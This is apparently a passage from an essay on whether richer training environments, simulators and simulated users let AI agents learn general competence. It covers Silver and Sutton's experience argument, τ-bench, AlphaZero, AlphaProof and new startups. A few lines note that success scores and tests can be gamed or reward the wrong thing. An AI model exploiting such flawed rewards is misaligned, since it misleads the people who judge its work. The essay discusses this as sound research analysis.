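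Silver and Sutton make a similar argument from history. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by making predictions and testing them against the world. If the second agent were instead experimenting in a simulator that had learned from the same 300-year-old books, every experiment would give a Newtonian result, and the agent would never find a reason to doubt Newton.

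The argument applies best to simulators that imitate people's descriptions. It is much weaker against hand-built simulators. Their designers' concepts limit which rules go in, but agents following those rules can still discover things the designers didn't expect, as happened in hide-and-seek.

Ding and Wang predict that real commercial supply networks, where a payment or a delivery confirms what happened, will beat pure simulation. They explain how experiments could prove them wrong but report no experiments. Both work for Alibaba, which has an interest in the answer because it runs large online marketplaces. Alibaba's Qwen result with the live search engine doesn't quite contradict their prediction, because they require an environment to respond reliably and complain that search engines shuffle their results. If each step of a six-step purchase works 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds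 only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). An agent learns little about its own mistakes from such failures.

### Simulated users

Many tasks also involve a person. In τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. It receives instructions that the agent can't see, such as to ask to exchange a pair of shoes but accept a refund, and the agent has to discover them through conversation. A simulated customer is cheap to run, always available, and can restart the conversation a thousand times.

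Real customers forget their order numbers, change their minds, misread replies or leave. A simulated customer may be too patient and too clear, and an agent trained with it could learn to ask six questions in a row because no customer ever left during training. If the same model plays both customer and agent, the two may also understand each other better than a real customer and the agent would.

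Kadian and colleagues' method for judging a navigation simulator would also work for simulated customers. Researchers could have nine agents serve them and then serve real customers, and see whether the same agents do best with both. Comparing transcripts for realism is a weaker test, since a conversation can sound natural even if the simulated customer gives in too easily.

Silver and Sutton's distinction between two kinds of human feedback suggests a deeper limit on simulated users. An expert can read a cake recipe and judge whether it is good, or someone can bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted. Only the second kind of feedback reports a consequence of the recipe. A simulated user can word its opinion as a taste report, but it hasn't tasted anything, so training on its answers teaches the agent what people would be expected to say about the cake.

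### Would better environments bring a sudden jump?

Ngo predicted in 2020 that environments would become a bottleneck. If they are one now, companies that build better environments might make unusually fast progress. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues against expecting this. The post responds to people who did expect it because they thought companies had so far trained on poor environments.

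Its main reply is that better environments were probably already responsible for much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend is made up of many improvements that look like breakthroughs to the people working on them, and progress would have slowed without them. Further improvements to environments should therefore help sustain the trend rather than push progress above it. If companies have only just begun to take environments seriously, they will be diverting effort from other work that was nearly as useful.

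The post also estimates what companies could afford, using guesses of about $30 billion for OpenAI's 2025 spending and about $6 billion for Anthropic's. A twentieth of such a budget could reach $1 billion, which would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Practising on one hard programming task might cost $10 to $1,000 in computing (100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each), so it could make sense to spend a similar amount on building the task.

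Judging by these sums, variety is more affordable than Shah feared, at least for software. But these environments are for models that have already learned from text, and a batch at $100 each is likely to contain many that are very similar. According to the post, AI systems might eventually build good environments themselves and speed up their own progress, but this will probably happen gradually, because systems that can't yet do the whole job can already help people with parts of it.

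The argument is about how fast environments improve, and it doesn't establish whether they will become rich enough for general competence. Steady improvement could reach that point or stop short of it.

### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton think models will run out of useful things to learn from human data. They say developers have already used most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, or will soon, and that new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from it. A fixed method for generating artificial data isn't enough either, because a stronger agent soon has nothing left to learn from it. They argue that the data has to improve as the agent does, which happens when the agent learns from its own experience.

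Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It began with about 100,000 proofs derived from human work, then generated about 100 million more while a proof-checking program accepted or rejected its steps. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It doesn't count as learning from scratch, but it suggests that an agent with an exact checker can make a lot of progress from a small amount of human data.

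In other areas of life, Silver and Sutton want agents to act in the real world over months or years. The reward would come from measurable consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Achieving even one simple goal might then require many skills, because the world is complex. Users could adjust which measurements count toward the reward.

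This plan relies on the real world rather than on simulated worlds being rich enough, so it faces the delays that made simulation attractive. The two men accept that a drug trial can't finish overnight, and even think such delays might keep progress from becoming dangerously fast.

The delay may matter less for software agents than for robots, though. A million copies of an assistant, each active around the clock, would match OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice in about 16 days. But nobody would use an assistant that began with random parameters, so a company can collect experience on this scale only if its agent is already useful. So far, developers have made agents useful by training them on human data.

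### AlphaZero and worlds without exact rules

People usually cite AlphaZero as evidence that an agent can learn without human examples. Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and trained a separate network for each game by self-play, starting from random parameters. It became stronger than any human player and found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

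The rules of the game specified exactly which position would follow each move, so the simulator had no errors, and the ε of the simulation lemma was zero. The rules also determined the winner, and no move could produce a false win. Few other activities have both an exact simulator and a measure of success that can't be gamed.

| Activity | What determines the result of an action | How the agent learns whether it succeeded |
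|---|---|---|
| Go | The rules | The rules |
| Formal proof | The rules of logic | A proof checker |
| Repairing software | The computer | Tests, which can miss a fault |
| Finding facts on the web | Whatever the web contains | A list of answers that somebody compiled |
| Improving a person's health | The body | Measurements that capture part of what matters |

Further down the table, the agent has to rely more on a model of the world that may be wrong and on a score that may reward the wrong thing. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) draws this contrast between Go and language-model agents' tasks, which often lack a reliable reward. It proposes a compromise in which the agent tries its own actions and learns from the results without a score. For example, an agent that submits a form with the date in the wrong format can learn from the error message. This helps the agent understand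 its environment, but people still have to demonstrate what is worth doing.

AlphaZero also succeeded without much variety, since each network played only one game. Its success is excellent evidence that an agent can discover knowledge people lack, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how to make one agent competent at many things.

### Companies betting on experience

Silver left DeepMind and became a director of a new London company, Ineffable Intelligence, in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge. He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The article adds that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still believe language models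 can achieve a lot.

Investors gave the company $1.1 billion in April, before it had an established commercial product (Exame, *Quem é David Silver*, 2026). In September, Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that the company had confirmed hiring four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, among others. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led the search for a better learning rule across 57 Atari games and will run reinforcement learning. The funding and hires are a sign that serious people think the idea is worth trying, but they aren't evidence that it works. Exame describes AlphaZero as the main model for the project, but AlphaZero was given the exact rules of the games it learned.

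Sutton has founded a company too, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed, his co-author on the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their aim as building agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" and say the world is vastly more complex than any simulator.

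They agree with Shah on that point, although they are far more hopeful about learning without human data. If Oak Lab's agents became generally competent by learning from the real world, that would show that an agent doesn't need human text, but it would leave open whether an agent needs the world's variety.
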